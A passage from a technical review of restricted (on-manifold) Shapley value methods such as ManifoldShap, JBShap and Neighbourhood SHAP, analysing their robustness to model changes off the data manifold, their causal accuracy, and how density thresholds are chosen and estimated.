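Neither interventional nor conditional values satisfy this for any finite $T$. Yeh and colleagues show why with the model $f_1=x_1$, two independent standard normal features, and an input $(0,t)$ where $t$ is very large. A second model, $f_2$, adds $C$ to $f_1$ whenever $x_2=t$. The density there is so low that the definition allows a large $C$. But every completion for the coalition $\{2\}$ has $x_2=t$, so the coalition's worth changes by $C$.

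If the retained region is $D_\varepsilon$, restricted values are strong $T$-robust with $T=1/\varepsilon$. The proof takes two steps. Inside the region $p(y)>\varepsilon$, so the outputs differ there by less than $\delta/\varepsilon$. Both worths are averages over the same distribution of completions, all of them inside the region, and two such averages cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the outputs:

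$$|v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[|f_1(X)-f_2(X)|\;\big|\;do(X_S=x_S),X\in D_\varepsilon\bigr]\le\delta/\varepsilon.$$

An attribution is a weighted average of differences between two worths, so it can move by up to $2\delta/\varepsilon$.

The constant $1/\varepsilon$ can be very large. For ten independent standard normal features, the density never exceeds about 0.0001, so $1/\varepsilon$ is at least about 10,000. But $\delta$ is on the same scale as the density, so a large $1/\varepsilon$ does not necessarily make the bound $\delta/\varepsilon$ large. This bound is the difference that the definition allows at the edge of the retained region.

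The guarantee also holds partly because the method does not explain unusual inputs. If $t$ is large enough, $(0,t)$ lies outside $D_\varepsilon$, so this point has no restricted Shapley values that changing the model could alter.

Taufiq and colleagues object that this definition still limits how much the models may differ in sparse regions, although someone who tampers with a model there need not respect any limit. Their alternative, subspace $T$-robustness, considers only the difference on a chosen region $Z'$:

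$$|f_1(y)-f_2(y)|\le\delta\ \text{ for all }y\in Z'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le T\delta\ \text{ for all }S.$$

Restricted values satisfy this with $T=1$ for every $Z'$ that contains $Z$. All the completions lie in $Z$, where the outputs differ by at most $\delta$, so their averages also differ by at most $\delta$.

If two models agree everywhere on $Z$, then $\delta=0$ and their restricted Shapley values are identical. This is why every model $x_1+c(x_1-x_2)$ in the previous section received 0.25 for each feature. This property also protects against Slack and colleagues' attack on audits, but only if all the changed outputs lie outside $Z$.

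Interventional and conditional values both fail this definition if $Z'$ leaves out any of the data. The proof uses the empty coalition, where the value function equals the average prediction under either method. Adding a constant $K$ to the model's outputs outside $Z'$ raises that average by $K$ times the share of the data there, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large.

This example is a weaker objection to conditional values than it sounds. It does not show that they respond to outputs that no test could check, because real data do reach the altered region. If $Z'$ leaves out 0.1% of the data, moving the average by 1 requires $K=1{,}000$. The mean squared difference between the two models is then also 1,000, which would almost certainly show up on an ordinary test set of several thousand rows.

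Robustness does not make an attribution informative either. In the three-by-three grid that illustrated the theorem of Günther and colleagues, the prediction was 0.6 and the average was zero. If the calculation is restricted to the three diagonal cells, fixing either feature leaves only the input's own cell, so each single-feature coalition is worth 0.6 and each feature receives 0.3. The outputs off the diagonal no longer affect these attributions, but neither do the model's predictions in the other two diagonal cells, so the user still learns nothing about those predictions.

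### Closeness to the interventional distribution

Many value functions ignore the model's outputs outside $Z$. One that gives every coalition the worth $f(x)$ is robust in this sense, but it is useless because every feature's Shapley value is then zero. Taufiq and colleagues therefore look for the robust value function closest to the interventional one.

Their Proposition 8 covers value functions that average the model's output over some distribution $r$ of full inputs. These can be subspace robust on $Z$ only if $r$ puts all its probability on $Z$. Otherwise, large enough changes to the model's output outside $Z$ could move the average by any amount.

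The proposition measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It also equals half the integral of the absolute difference between their densities. The interventional distribution gives the event "outside $Z$" probability $1-q(S)$ and $r$ gives it probability zero, so the distance is at least $1-q(S)$. The restricted distribution attains this bound. Its density inside $Z$ is the interventional density divided by $q(S)$, so it is never lower than the interventional density there. The excess inside $Z$ and the shortfall outside each integrate to $1-q(S)$, so the distance, half their sum, is $1-q(S)$.

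Taufiq and colleagues conclude that, among these robust methods, ManifoldShap best approximates interventional Shapley values. The proof does not support such a strong claim, because other distributions attain the same minimum distance. The last step requires only that the density inside $Z$ is nowhere below the interventional density, so the missing probability $1-q(S)$ can go anywhere inside $Z$ without changing the distance.

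For example, suppose a coalition has four possible completions. A and B lie in $Z$ and have interventional probability 0.3 each, while C and D lie outside $Z$ and have probability 0.2 each.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Restricted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All missing probability to A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
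| All missing probability to B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the model returns 0 at A and 1 at B, the coalition has a value of 0.5 under the restricted distribution, but 0.3 and 0.7 under the other two. All three distributions are equally good by the standard of Proposition 8.

Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does single out the restricted distribution. The divergence of $r$ from the interventional distribution $p_{do}$ is the average, under $r$, of $\log(r/p_{do})$. Inside $Z$, $p_{do}$ equals $q(S)$ times the restricted density $p_Z$, so for any $r$ that puts all its probability in $Z$,

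$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{do})=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_Z)-\log q(S).$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only if $r=p_Z$. The restricted distribution is therefore the unique minimiser, with divergence $-\log q(S)$. In the table, its divergence is $-\log 0.6\approx0.51$, compared with about 0.59 for each of the other two distributions.

This is a known property of conditioning on an event and is not specific to Shapley values. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) proves it for probabilities of text strings, and Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025) use it in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* to generate samples that obey physical laws.

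A more direct argument for the restricted distribution is that it preserves the relative weights of the completions it keeps. If one retained completion is twice as likely as another under the interventional distribution, it remains twice as likely after the restriction. The alternatives in the table change the relative weights by favouring A or B for no reason. But neither this argument nor the divergence guarantees that the attributions will be close to the interventional ones, as shown by the attribution of 0.25 to an ignored feature.

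### Weighting outputs by density

The hard cut-off treats a completion just above the threshold as fully valid and one just below it as worthless. Yeh and colleagues avoid the threshold by multiplying the model's output by the density. Their Joint Baseline Shapley, or JBShap, takes the missing features from a single baseline input $x'$ and defines

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

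A second version, RJBShap, averages this product over random baselines. Both versions are strong $T$-robust with $T=1$, because changing the model changes the worth by $|f_1-f_2|\,p$ or an average of it, which is the quantity that definition bounds. Neither is subspace robust, because the model can change enough outside $Z'$ to outweigh the low density there.

Yeh and colleagues derive JBShap from axioms about how a value function should depend jointly on the model $f$ and the density $p$. Set relevance requires the worth of a coalition to depend only on $f$ and $p$ at inputs that have the coalition's feature values. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that affects neither $f$ nor $p$ adds nothing when it joins a coalition. The null axiom requires the worth of the empty coalition to depend only on $f$ and $p$ at the baseline $x'$. The value function must also be linear in $f$ and in $p$. The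 remaining axioms are symmetry, strong $T$-robustness and a version of efficiency in which the attributions sum to $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$.

The proof replaces $f$ and $p$ with versions that use the coalition's values from $x$ whatever the input. This does not change the coalition's worth, by set relevance. The new functions ignore the coalition's features, so the dummy axiom makes the coalition worth the same as the empty one. By the null axiom, that worth depends only on two numbers, $f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$ and $p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. It is linear in both, so it must be a constant times their product, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

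Linearity in the density is the least obvious of these axioms. Yeh and colleagues argue that if the data come from two populations, the worth should be the corresponding mixture of the two worths. But their proof also multiplies $p$ by an arbitrary constant, after which it is no longer a probability density. If the axiom covers only such mixtures, the unweighted rule $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$ also satisfies it, and only efficiency and robustness exclude that rule. The case for JBShap then depends on wanting the total to include the density, or on accepting this particular definition of robustness.

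Including density in the total makes sense for a classifier because, if $f(x)$ is close to the true probability of a label $y$ given $x$, then $f(x)p(x)$ is close to $p(y,x)$, the joint density of the label and the input. JBShap values then explain what makes this combination of input and label common in the data. They are also easier to compute than conditional values, since they require the density at each completion but no sampling from conditional distributions.

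However, this is a different question from why the model made its prediction. A model that always returns 1 uses no features, and its restricted Shapley values are all zero. But its JBShap values divide up $p(x)-p(x')$, so they describe only the data. Adding a constant to every prediction also changes JBShap attributions, but not interventional, conditional or restricted values.

Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which density weighting reverses the roles of two features. The features are independent standard normal variables and the model is $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$, which uses only the first. Multiplying by the density gives

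$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The first feature cancels out, so its RJBShap value is zero for every input. The second feature receives the whole total, even though the model ignores it. At the input $(2,0)$, with baselines drawn from the data distribution, the second feature's value is about 0.05.

For comparison, if $Z$ is the disc around the origin that holds 99.9% of the data, the restricted Shapley values at $(2,0)$ are about 4.48 for the first feature and 0.06 for the second. The model was designed to cancel the density, so real models will rarely give results this bad, but partial cancellation can happen whenever predictions rise where data are scarce.

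The example is flawed as a comparison with interventional values. The average of $\exp(X_1^2/2)$ over a standard normal variable is infinite, so the interventional baseline does not exist. The restricted baseline is about 2.85, but it grows without limit as the disc expands, so the restricted attribution of the first feature depends heavily on the cut-off.

### Weighting completions by distance

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, mainly to compare $x$ with similar inputs, though the method also reduces the influence of off-manifold inputs. It gives each completion a weight that falls with the distance between its filled-in values and those of $x$, for example $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and the bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The baseline becomes a weighted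 average of predictions near $x$. A very large bandwidth gives the ordinary calculation, and all the attributions shrink to zero as the bandwidth does.

Comparing a data point only with similar points can reverse the sign of an attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that, for a hot day in a bicycle rental dataset, temperature had a positive attribution when they compared the day with all days but a negative one when they compared it with similar days. Rentals generally rise with temperature, but they fall slightly among very hot days.

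Completions with a high weight tend to lie near the data because they are close to $x$, which is usually a typical input. But the method doesn't check the density, so a completion close to $x$ still gets a high weight even if it falls in a gap between data points.

Neighbourhood SHAP can also give a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores, even when the filled-in values come from the marginal distribution. In the binary example with $\sigma=1$, the first feature receives about 0.21 and the second, which the model ignores, receives about −0.06. For the empty coalition, rows with $x_2=1$ get more weight, and most of those rows also have $x_1=1$, which raises the baseline. Once the second feature is in the coalition, its value no longer affects the weights, so the average prediction falls.

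## Why the restriction makes attributions less causally faithful

Restricted Shapley values differ from interventional ones because they average the model's outputs over fewer completions. Taufiq and colleagues define causal accuracy as closeness to the interventional values, and they accept that the restriction lowers it. The reduction depends on how many completions fall outside the retained region and how differently the model behaves there.

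### The error at one coalition

Take one coalition $S$ and sort its interventional completions into those inside $Z$ and those outside. Let $a$ be the mean prediction on the completions inside and $b$ the mean prediction on those outside. The retained share $q$ is the fraction inside, so the interventional worth is

$$v(S)=q\,a+(1-q)\,b.$$

The restricted worth is simply $a$. Subtracting one from the other gives the error,

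$$v_Z(S)-v(S)=a-qa-(1-q)b=(1-q)(a-b).$$

In the binary example, the coalition $\{2\}$ keeps $(1,1)$ and loses $(0,1)$, so $q=0.5$, $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the error is 0.5. The coalition $\{1\}$ also loses half its completions, but the model returns 1 on every completion, so $a=b$ and the error is 0.

If all the model's outputs lie in a range of length $R$, then $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $R$, and

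$$|v_Z(S)-v(S)|\le(1-q)R.$$

A model that returns its highest value everywhere in $Z$ and its lowest everywhere else reaches this bound. For a classifier that outputs a probability, $R=1$, so a coalition that keeps 90% of its completions has an error of at most 0.1.

Estimating $q$ requires only the data and the membership test, but computing $b$ requires averaging the outputs that the restriction is meant to ignore. In the earlier models $x_1+c(x_1-x_2)$, changing $c$ can change $b$ by an arbitrarily large amount without affecting $a$. So no bound on the error can hold for every model, and a large error does not by itself show which of the two values is misleading.

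### From coalitions to attributions

Write $e(S)$ for the error at coalition $S$. The Shapley formula is linear in the worths, so the error in feature $i$'s attribution is

$$\phi_i^Z-\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,\bigl[e(S\cup\{i\})-e(S)\bigr],$$

where $\phi_i^Z$ is the restricted value and $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. Only differences between errors matter. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that adding the same constant to the worth of every coalition leaves all Shapley values unchanged, so an error equal for every coalition would cancel.

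In practice the errors never cancel completely, because the full coalition is worth $f(x)$ under both definitions, so $e(N)=0$ for every model. They come closest when every coalition except the full one has the same error $k$. The errors then cancel except when feature $i$ joins last, which has weight $1/d$, so every feature's attribution shifts by $-k/d$. In the salary example, the restriction lowered the average prediction from 40,000 to 36,000, an error of −4,000 at the empty coalition. If all the other partial coalitions had the same error and the model had ten features, each feature's attribution would rise by 400, including any feature that the model ignores. The ranking of the features by attribution would stay the same.

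Errors that differ between coalitions can change the ranking of features. In the binary example, $\{2\}$ has an error of 0.5 and the other three coalitions have none. When feature 2 joins first, this error adds 0.5 to its contribution and subtracts 0.5 from the contribution of feature 1, which joins next. Each order has weight 1/2, so feature 2's Shapley value rises by 0.25 and feature 1's falls by 0.25.

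Applying the bound to each coalition gives

$$|\phi_i^Z-\phi_i|\le R\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,\bigl[(1-q(S))+(1-q(S\cup\{i\}))\bigr].$$

This adds the average share of completions discarded before feature $i$ joins to the average share discarded after, and multiplies the sum by $R$. A user who knows the range of the outputs can compute it without running the model on inputs outside $Z$.

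### How fixing one feature selects the values of others

In the interventional calculation, the fixed values do not influence the filled-in ones. Under the restriction they do, because each completion is tested as a whole. If two features are positively correlated and one is fixed at a high value, the completions that pass will mostly have a high value for the other.

This effect is called selection bias. Two quantities that are unrelated in a population can become related among cases selected on the basis of both. Here, the restriction selects only points in $Z$, so a feature that the model ignores changes the average prediction by changing which values of the other features are included.

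The restriction can also affect the attributions of features that the membership test does not examine. Suppose a lender's model takes three features, age, life stage and income, and outputs just the income in thousands. Let $Z$ contain every input whose life stage fits its age. The average income is 40 thousand over all applicants and 46 thousand among the 20% whose life stage is "middle". The applicant whose output is being explained is 35 years old and earns 52 thousand.

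- With nothing fixed, the worth is 40, because every row of the data obeys the rule.
- With the age fixed at 35, only donor rows with the life stage "middle" pass, so the worth is 46.
- With the life stage fixed at "middle", only donors of a matching age pass. These are the same rows, so the worth is again 46.
- With both fixed, every donor row passes, and the worth returns to 40.
- Any coalition that contains the income is worth 52.

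The restricted Shapley values are 10 for income and 1 each for age and life stage, while the interventional values are 12 for income and 0 for the other two. Age and life stage receive credit even though the model ignores both and the rule that defines $Z$ does not involve income. This happens because discarding a completion discards the whole donor row, including its income.

### A Gaussian example

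With continuous features, the size of the effect depends on the cut-off. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.85, let the model be $f=x_1$, and let the input to explain be $(2,2)$. The density of such a pair is constant along ellipses, so the region above a density threshold is the inside of an ellipse. The ellipse that holds a share $\alpha$ of the data is

$$\frac{x_1^2-1.7\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{0.2775}<c,\qquad c=-2\ln(1-\alpha),$$

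where $1.7=2\times0.85$ and $0.2775=1-0.85^2$. The formula for $c$ holds because the left-hand side has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Setting $x_2=2$ and completing the square gives

$$(x_1-1.7)^2<0.2775\,(c-4).$$

So once $x_2$ is fixed at 2, the filled-in $x_1$ must lie within $1.7\pm\sqrt{0.2775(c-4)}$. The interventional calculation draws $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution, whose mean is 0. The restricted calculation keeps only the draws between the two limits, $l$ and $u$, and their mean is

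$$v_Z(\{2\})=\frac{n(l)-n(u)}{\Phi(u)-\Phi(l)}.$$

Here $n$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The denominator is the retained share.

The empty coalition has value 0 by symmetry, and both coalitions that contain feature 1 have value 2. The Shapley value of feature 2 is therefore half of $v_Z(\{2\})$, and that of feature 1 is 2 minus this amount.

| Calculation | Allowed $x_1$ when $x_2=2$ | Retained share of $\{2\}$ | Worth of $\{2\}$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
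|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | any | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Restricted, $\alpha=0.999999$ | −0.86 to 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| Restricted, $\alpha=0.999$ | 0.05 to 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| Restricted, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.50 to 2.90 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| Restricted, $\alpha=0.9$ | 1.29 to 2.11 | 0.08 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | any | not applicable | 1.70 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

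A region that leaves out one data point in a thousand gives the ignored feature a fifth of the total, and a region that leaves out only one in a million still gives it 0.17. The input $(2,2)$ itself drops out of the ellipse when $\alpha$ falls to about 0.885, and just above that level feature 2 receives about 0.83.

The error identity explains the row for $\alpha=0.99$. The mean prediction is 1.13 for the retained completions and −0.50 for the discarded ones. Multiplying the difference, 1.63, by the discarded share of 0.69 gives an error of 1.13, half of which is attributed to feature 2.

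### Discarded data and discarded completions

At $\alpha=0.99$, the region $Z$ excludes 1% of the data but 69% of the completions for the coalition $\{2\}$. The share of completions retained, $q(S)$, is the probability that $Z$ contains a mixture of $x$ and a row of the data. The parameter $\alpha$ does not control this share, because it is only the probability that $Z$ contains a row of the data.

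Averaging the retained share over inputs $x$ drawn from the data gives the probability that $Z$ contains a mixture of two unrelated rows, one supplying the coalition's values and the other the rest. For $\{2\}$ in the Gaussian example, this probability is about 74%, so the restriction discards about a quarter of the completions on average. The probability for mixtures differs from the probability that $Z$ contains a real row by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of mixtures and real data. If the coalition's features are independent of the others, these distributions are the same, so the two probabilities are equal.

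The retained share also depends on the input. At $\alpha=0.99$, the coalition $\{2\}$ keeps 89% of its completions for the input $(0,0)$, 74% for $(1,1)$ and 31% for $(2,2)$. The ignored feature receives attributions of 0, 0.20 and 0.56 respectively. The restriction is therefore least faithful for unusual inputs. Janzing and colleagues say it is particularly interesting to know why a prediction is far from the average for outliers.

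For a classifier with the same features, region and input, the general bound on the error in either attribution is 0.70. Since no attribution of a probability can exceed 1, this bound rules out very little. A high $\alpha$ alone therefore does not give a useful guarantee of causal accuracy, and a user who wants such a guarantee has to check the retained shares for the specific input.

### When the error disappears

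The identity implies that a coalition has no error exactly when it keeps all its completions or the mean prediction is the same inside and outside $Z$. The two means can match by symmetry. If the input in the Gaussian example is $(2,0)$ instead of $(2,2)$, fixing $x_2=0$ centres the allowed interval at 0, and feature 2 receives zero at every cut-off that keeps the input in $Z$. Whether they match depends on the model and input, and checking requires running the model on the discarded completions.

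Proposition 4 of Taufiq and colleagues gives conditions under which the restricted values satisfy sensitivity, meaning that a feature the model never uses receives zero. It assumes that each input can be set independently. The region must be a box, $Z=Z_1\times\dots\times Z_d$, with one range per feature, and the unused feature must always fall within its range.

The proof uses the box's test, which a completion passes if each filled-in value lies in that feature's range. The unused feature $i$ always passes, so taking its value from $x$ instead of a donor row doesn't change the test result. It doesn't change the model's output either. The numerator and denominator of the ratio form are therefore the same for $S$ and $S\cup\{i\}$, so feature $i$ adds nothing to any coalition.

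This argument holds as long as membership in $Z$ does not depend on the unused feature, whatever the region's shape in the other features. Density regions rarely meet even this weaker condition, since nearly every feature has some values rare enough to push an input below the threshold. An ignored feature can therefore receive credit even when the features are independent. For two independent standard normal features, the region is a disc. With $f=x_1^2$, the input $(2,2)$ and a disc that holds 99% of the data, the second feature receives about −0.05, because fixing $x_2=2$ excludes more of the large values of $x_1$ and lowers the average prediction.

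A single missing combination can break the condition. Mase and colleagues consider three binary features, the model $x_1-2x_2$ and the input $(0,0,0)$. The unused third feature receives zero if all eight combinations are equally common, but 2/63, or about 0.03, if $(1,1,0)$ is impossible and the other seven are equally common. They use their own method, cohort Shapley, which averages predictions over the observed rows that resemble $x$ on the coalition's features. ManifoldShap also gives the third feature 2/63 if $Z$ contains the seven possible combinations. Fixing $x_3=0$ rules out $x_1=x_2=1$, which raises the average prediction from −3/7 to −1/3.

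If the features are independent and $Z$ is a box, the restricted values are exactly the interventional values for the data inside that box. Features that the model ignores then receive zero, even if the box excludes some of their values. The attributions of features that the model uses can still change, because restricting the data can change the average prediction that the method compares with $f(x)$. They equal the original interventional values only if the restriction doesn't change the relevant averages.

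Enlarging the region also reduces the error, and Taufiq and colleagues write that restricted values tend towards interventional ones as the density threshold $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. This holds in the Gaussian example, where the density is positive everywhere, but not when some completions have zero density. If two binary features always agree, the pair $(0,1)$ stays outside $Z$ however low the threshold, so the restricted values don't converge to the interventional ones. The same is true for the 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

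### Thin regions and conditional values

In the Gaussian table, the restricted values approach the conditional ones as the ellipse shrinks. A tighter correlation has a similar effect at a fixed $\alpha$, because it makes the ellipse thinner. With a correlation of 0.99 and $\alpha=0.99$, $x_1$ must lie between 1.66 and 2.30 when $x_2=2$, and only about 4% of completions fall in that range. The ignored feature's restricted value is then 0.96, compared with a conditional value of 0.99. Taufiq and colleagues observed this convergence when they increased the correlation in an experiment, and describe it as a potential failure mode of their method.

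The reason is that in a thin region the coalition's values leave little room for the others. Suppose that the model's output varies by at most $\eta$ over the points of $Z$ that share the coalition's values, and that a fraction $r$ of the real data with those values lies outside $Z$. Then

$$|v_Z(S)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]|\le\eta+rR.$$

The restricted worth averages outputs over these points with interventional weights. Using conditional weights on the same points changes the result by at most $\eta$, and adding back the data outside $Z$ changes it by at most $rR$. If $Z$ is so thin that fixing the coalition nearly determines the prediction, $\eta$ is small and the interventional calculation gives roughly the conditional answer.

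The two methods can still give different values if very different predictions are possible given the coalition's values. ManifoldShap values need not lie between the conditional and interventional values, although Taufiq and colleagues call the method a compromise between them. In the binary example, the ignored feature's value is 0 under the interventional calculation, 0.2 under the conditional one and 0.25 under the restricted one. The restricted value is higher than the conditional one because only the restriction removes the rare pair $(0,1)$ altogether.

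### Whether the model "really" ignores the feature

Taufiq and colleagues have a defence of the failure of sensitivity. They define a second model,

$$h(x)=\mathbb{1}(x\in Z)\,f(x),$$

which equals $f$ inside $Z$ and 0 outside. If membership in $Z$ depends on feature $i$, then $h$ depends on feature $i$ as well, even if $f$ does not. Since nobody can tell $f$ and $h$ apart on $Z$, they argue, it would be misleading to give feature $i$ zero attribution.

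The restricted attributions of $f$ and $h$ are indeed identical, but $f$ ignores the feature, so a nonzero attribution would be just as misleading for $f$ as a zero attribution is for $h$. The argument also conflicts with ManifoldShap's own attributions for the constant model $f=1$. In that case $h$ is the indicator of $Z$, which depends on every feature if $Z$ is an ellipse. By the same reasoning every feature should receive credit, yet ManifoldShap gives them all zero.

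Frye and colleagues make a better case for conditional values that also applies to restricted ones. If the features obey an exact equation, one can solve it for one feature, such as gender, and substitute the result into the model. The new formula does not contain gender, but it makes the same prediction for every person in the data. They tried an approximate version on US census data by fine-tuning an income-prediction network to depend less on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. The interventional importance of sex, averaged over the data, was zero for the new network, while the conditional values explained both networks similarly. An auditor who saw only the zero would conclude that the network had stopped treating men and women differently, although its decisions had barely changed.

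This reasoning is convincing when the retained region leaves open which feature the model uses. In the binary example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ return the same outputs on both retained pairs, so an equal split is fair given only those pairs. In the Gaussian example, the ellipse has an interior, so one can hold $x_1$ fixed, vary $x_2$ without leaving $Z$, and see that the output never changes. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ also disagree almost everywhere in the ellipse, with a mean squared difference of 0.3 over the data, which any test set would reveal. Outputs inside $Z$ therefore establish that the model ignores $x_2$ there, but $x_2$ still receives 0.56 because of how completions are selected, not because of any doubt about the model.

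Yeh and colleagues note that some researchers see giving credit to unused features as a strength of conditional methods, while others see it as a flaw. Mase and colleagues consider such credit essential in work on fairness, where an algorithm that never reads a person's race may still use variables associated with it. But they add that it would be bad advice to tell a loan applicant to change a feature the model does not use.

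Restricted values are awkward to use even for the fairness purpose, because the credit they give does not measure the strength of the association. In the Gaussian table, the correlation is 0.85 throughout, but the ignored feature's restricted value ranges from 0.17 to 0.80 depending on $\alpha$. No accepted set of axioms determines which of these values is right, and Sarpong and Commey list an axiomatic characterisation of on-manifold Shapley values as an open problem.

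## How the density threshold is chosen

In practice, users choose the mass level α, the share of the data that the retained region must contain, and derive the density threshold ε from it, although they could set ε directly. In the Gaussian example, lowering α from 0.999999 to 0.9 raised the ignored feature's attribution from 0.17 to 0.80, so the choice of α can matter as much as the choice of method.

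### Why a density value does not carry over

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the units. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100. Doing the same to ten features divides the density by $100^{10}$, although the people and the model have not changed.

The appropriate threshold also depends on the number of features and their correlations. For 50 independent standard normal features, the density never exceeds about $10^{-20}$. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the data concentrate in a much smaller volume and the peak density is about 5,200. A threshold of 0.001 would exclude every possible input in the first case but not in the second.

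Taufiq and colleagues therefore set the threshold through α:

$$\varepsilon^{(\alpha)}=\sup\{\varepsilon\ge 0:\ \mathbb{P}(p(X)>\varepsilon)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The density threshold is the highest one that still keeps a share α of the data. *Clustering by Estimation of Density Level Sets at a Fixed Probability* takes the same approach to density-based clustering, which groups data by finding separate dense regions. The practitioner fixes a probability, which determines the threshold. Gan and Bailis give a practical reason for setting the threshold this way in the slides for their 2017 algorithm, *Scalable Kernel Density Classification via Threshold-Based Pruning*. Densities are unpredictable and have a "huge range of magnitudes", so their default threshold is the density that 1% of the data fall below.

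### Taking the threshold from held-out data

The true density is unknown, so the threshold ε has to come from estimated densities. One fits a density model to some of the rows and uses it to estimate the density at each remaining row. For α = 0.99, ε is the value that 1% of these held-out estimates fall below. Using the rows the model was fitted to would set ε too high, because density models tend to overestimate the density at those rows.

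Setting the threshold on the held-out rows keeps the retained share of the data roughly correct even if the density model is poor. However, a poor model still includes some empty areas in the region and excludes some well-populated ones.

The excluded share is still uncertain when few rows fall below the threshold. With 1,000 held-out rows and α = 0.99, about ten fall below it, and the true share will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%. At α = 0.999, which Taufiq and colleagues use in most of their synthetic experiments, a single row out of 1,000 determines the threshold.

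Tied densities cause a different problem, mainly with categorical features. In the binary example, where the two rare pairs have probability 0.05 each, α = 0.95 gives ε = 0.05. If the region includes only inputs with density above ε, it contains just the common pairs, which make up 90% of the data instead of the requested 95%. If it also includes inputs with density equal to ε, it contains all four pairs. The ignored feature receives 0.25 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so developers of software for such data should state which rule it uses.

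### The smallest region that holds the data

Many regions contain 99% of the data. Proposition 9 of Taufiq and colleagues singles out the density region because no region with at least as much of the data has a smaller volume. Write $P_\alpha$ for the density region, $Z$ for a competitor, and $|\cdot|$ for volume. The part the two regions share cancels out of the comparison. In the rest, $Z$ has only points of density at most ε, while $P_\alpha$ has only points of density at least ε. If $Z$ holds at least as much probability, then

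$$0\le\mathbb{P}(Z\setminus P_\alpha)-\mathbb{P}(P_\alpha\setminus Z)\le\varepsilon\,\bigl(|Z\setminus P_\alpha|-|P_\alpha\setminus Z|\bigr)=\varepsilon\,\bigl(|Z|-|P_\alpha|\bigr),$$

so $|Z|\ge|P_\alpha|$ whenever ε is positive. The result was not new: Rigollet and Vert (2006) credit it to Polonik (1997).

In the Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.85, the ellipse that holds 99% of the data has an area of about 15, while a square centred on the origin with the same share has an area of about 30. For the model $f=x_1$ at the input $(2,2)$, the ignored feature $x_2$ has a Shapley value of 0.56 with the ellipse but 0 with the square, because fixing $x_2=2$ in the square leaves $x_1$ free to vary equally far in both directions. But the square also includes $(2,-2)$, which the data practically never contain. Minimising the volume removes such corners, and this gives the ignored feature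 credit.

With enough data, an estimated density region approaches the true one. *Estimation of density level sets with a given probability content* (Cadre, Pelletier and Pudlo, 2013) derives the exact rate at which the volume of wrongly classified points shrinks when both the density and the threshold come from a kernel estimate, described below. In a similar earlier result, from *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, that volume falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, where $n$ is the number of rows, $d$ the number of features and $h$ the width of the kernel. Both results apply to very large samples and do not measure the error in a region estimated from a particular dataset.

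### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually Gaussian, on every data point and averages the bumps. It assumes little about the shape of the data, but calculating the density at any one point requires using every data point. According to Stanford Future Data Systems, computing the densities of a million points this way takes about two hours on an ordinary processor.

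Gan and Bailis's algorithm, tKDC, saves time by estimating a point's density only precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. It divides the data into nested boxes and counts the points in each. From the distance between a box and the point being classified, it calculates the most and the least that the data in the box could add to the density at that point. It then splits the boxes with the largest uncertainty until the upper bound on the density falls below the threshold or the lower bound rises above it. It can misclassify a point only if the point's density is within a chosen margin of the threshold.

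The expected saving shrinks as features are added. For 100 million points, it is a factor of about 10,000 with two features but only 10 with eight. These figures fit the formula $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points and $d$ is the number of features. For 50 features, the formula gives a factor of 1.4.

The kernel estimate also becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so halving the error takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as much data.

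| Features | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 20 | 64 times |
| 50 | about 11,600 times |

The estimate typically errs by blurring the density. Suppose the kernels in the Gaussian example are round, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate is then, on average, the density of a wider Gaussian with a correlation of 0.68. If α stays at 0.99, the values of $x_1$ allowed when $x_2=2$ run from −0.10 to 2.82 instead of 0.50 to 2.90. The ignored feature's attribution falls from 0.56 to 0.36 because the estimated region admits completions that the correct region would exclude, although the drop looks like an improvement in causal accuracy.

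### Variational autoencoders

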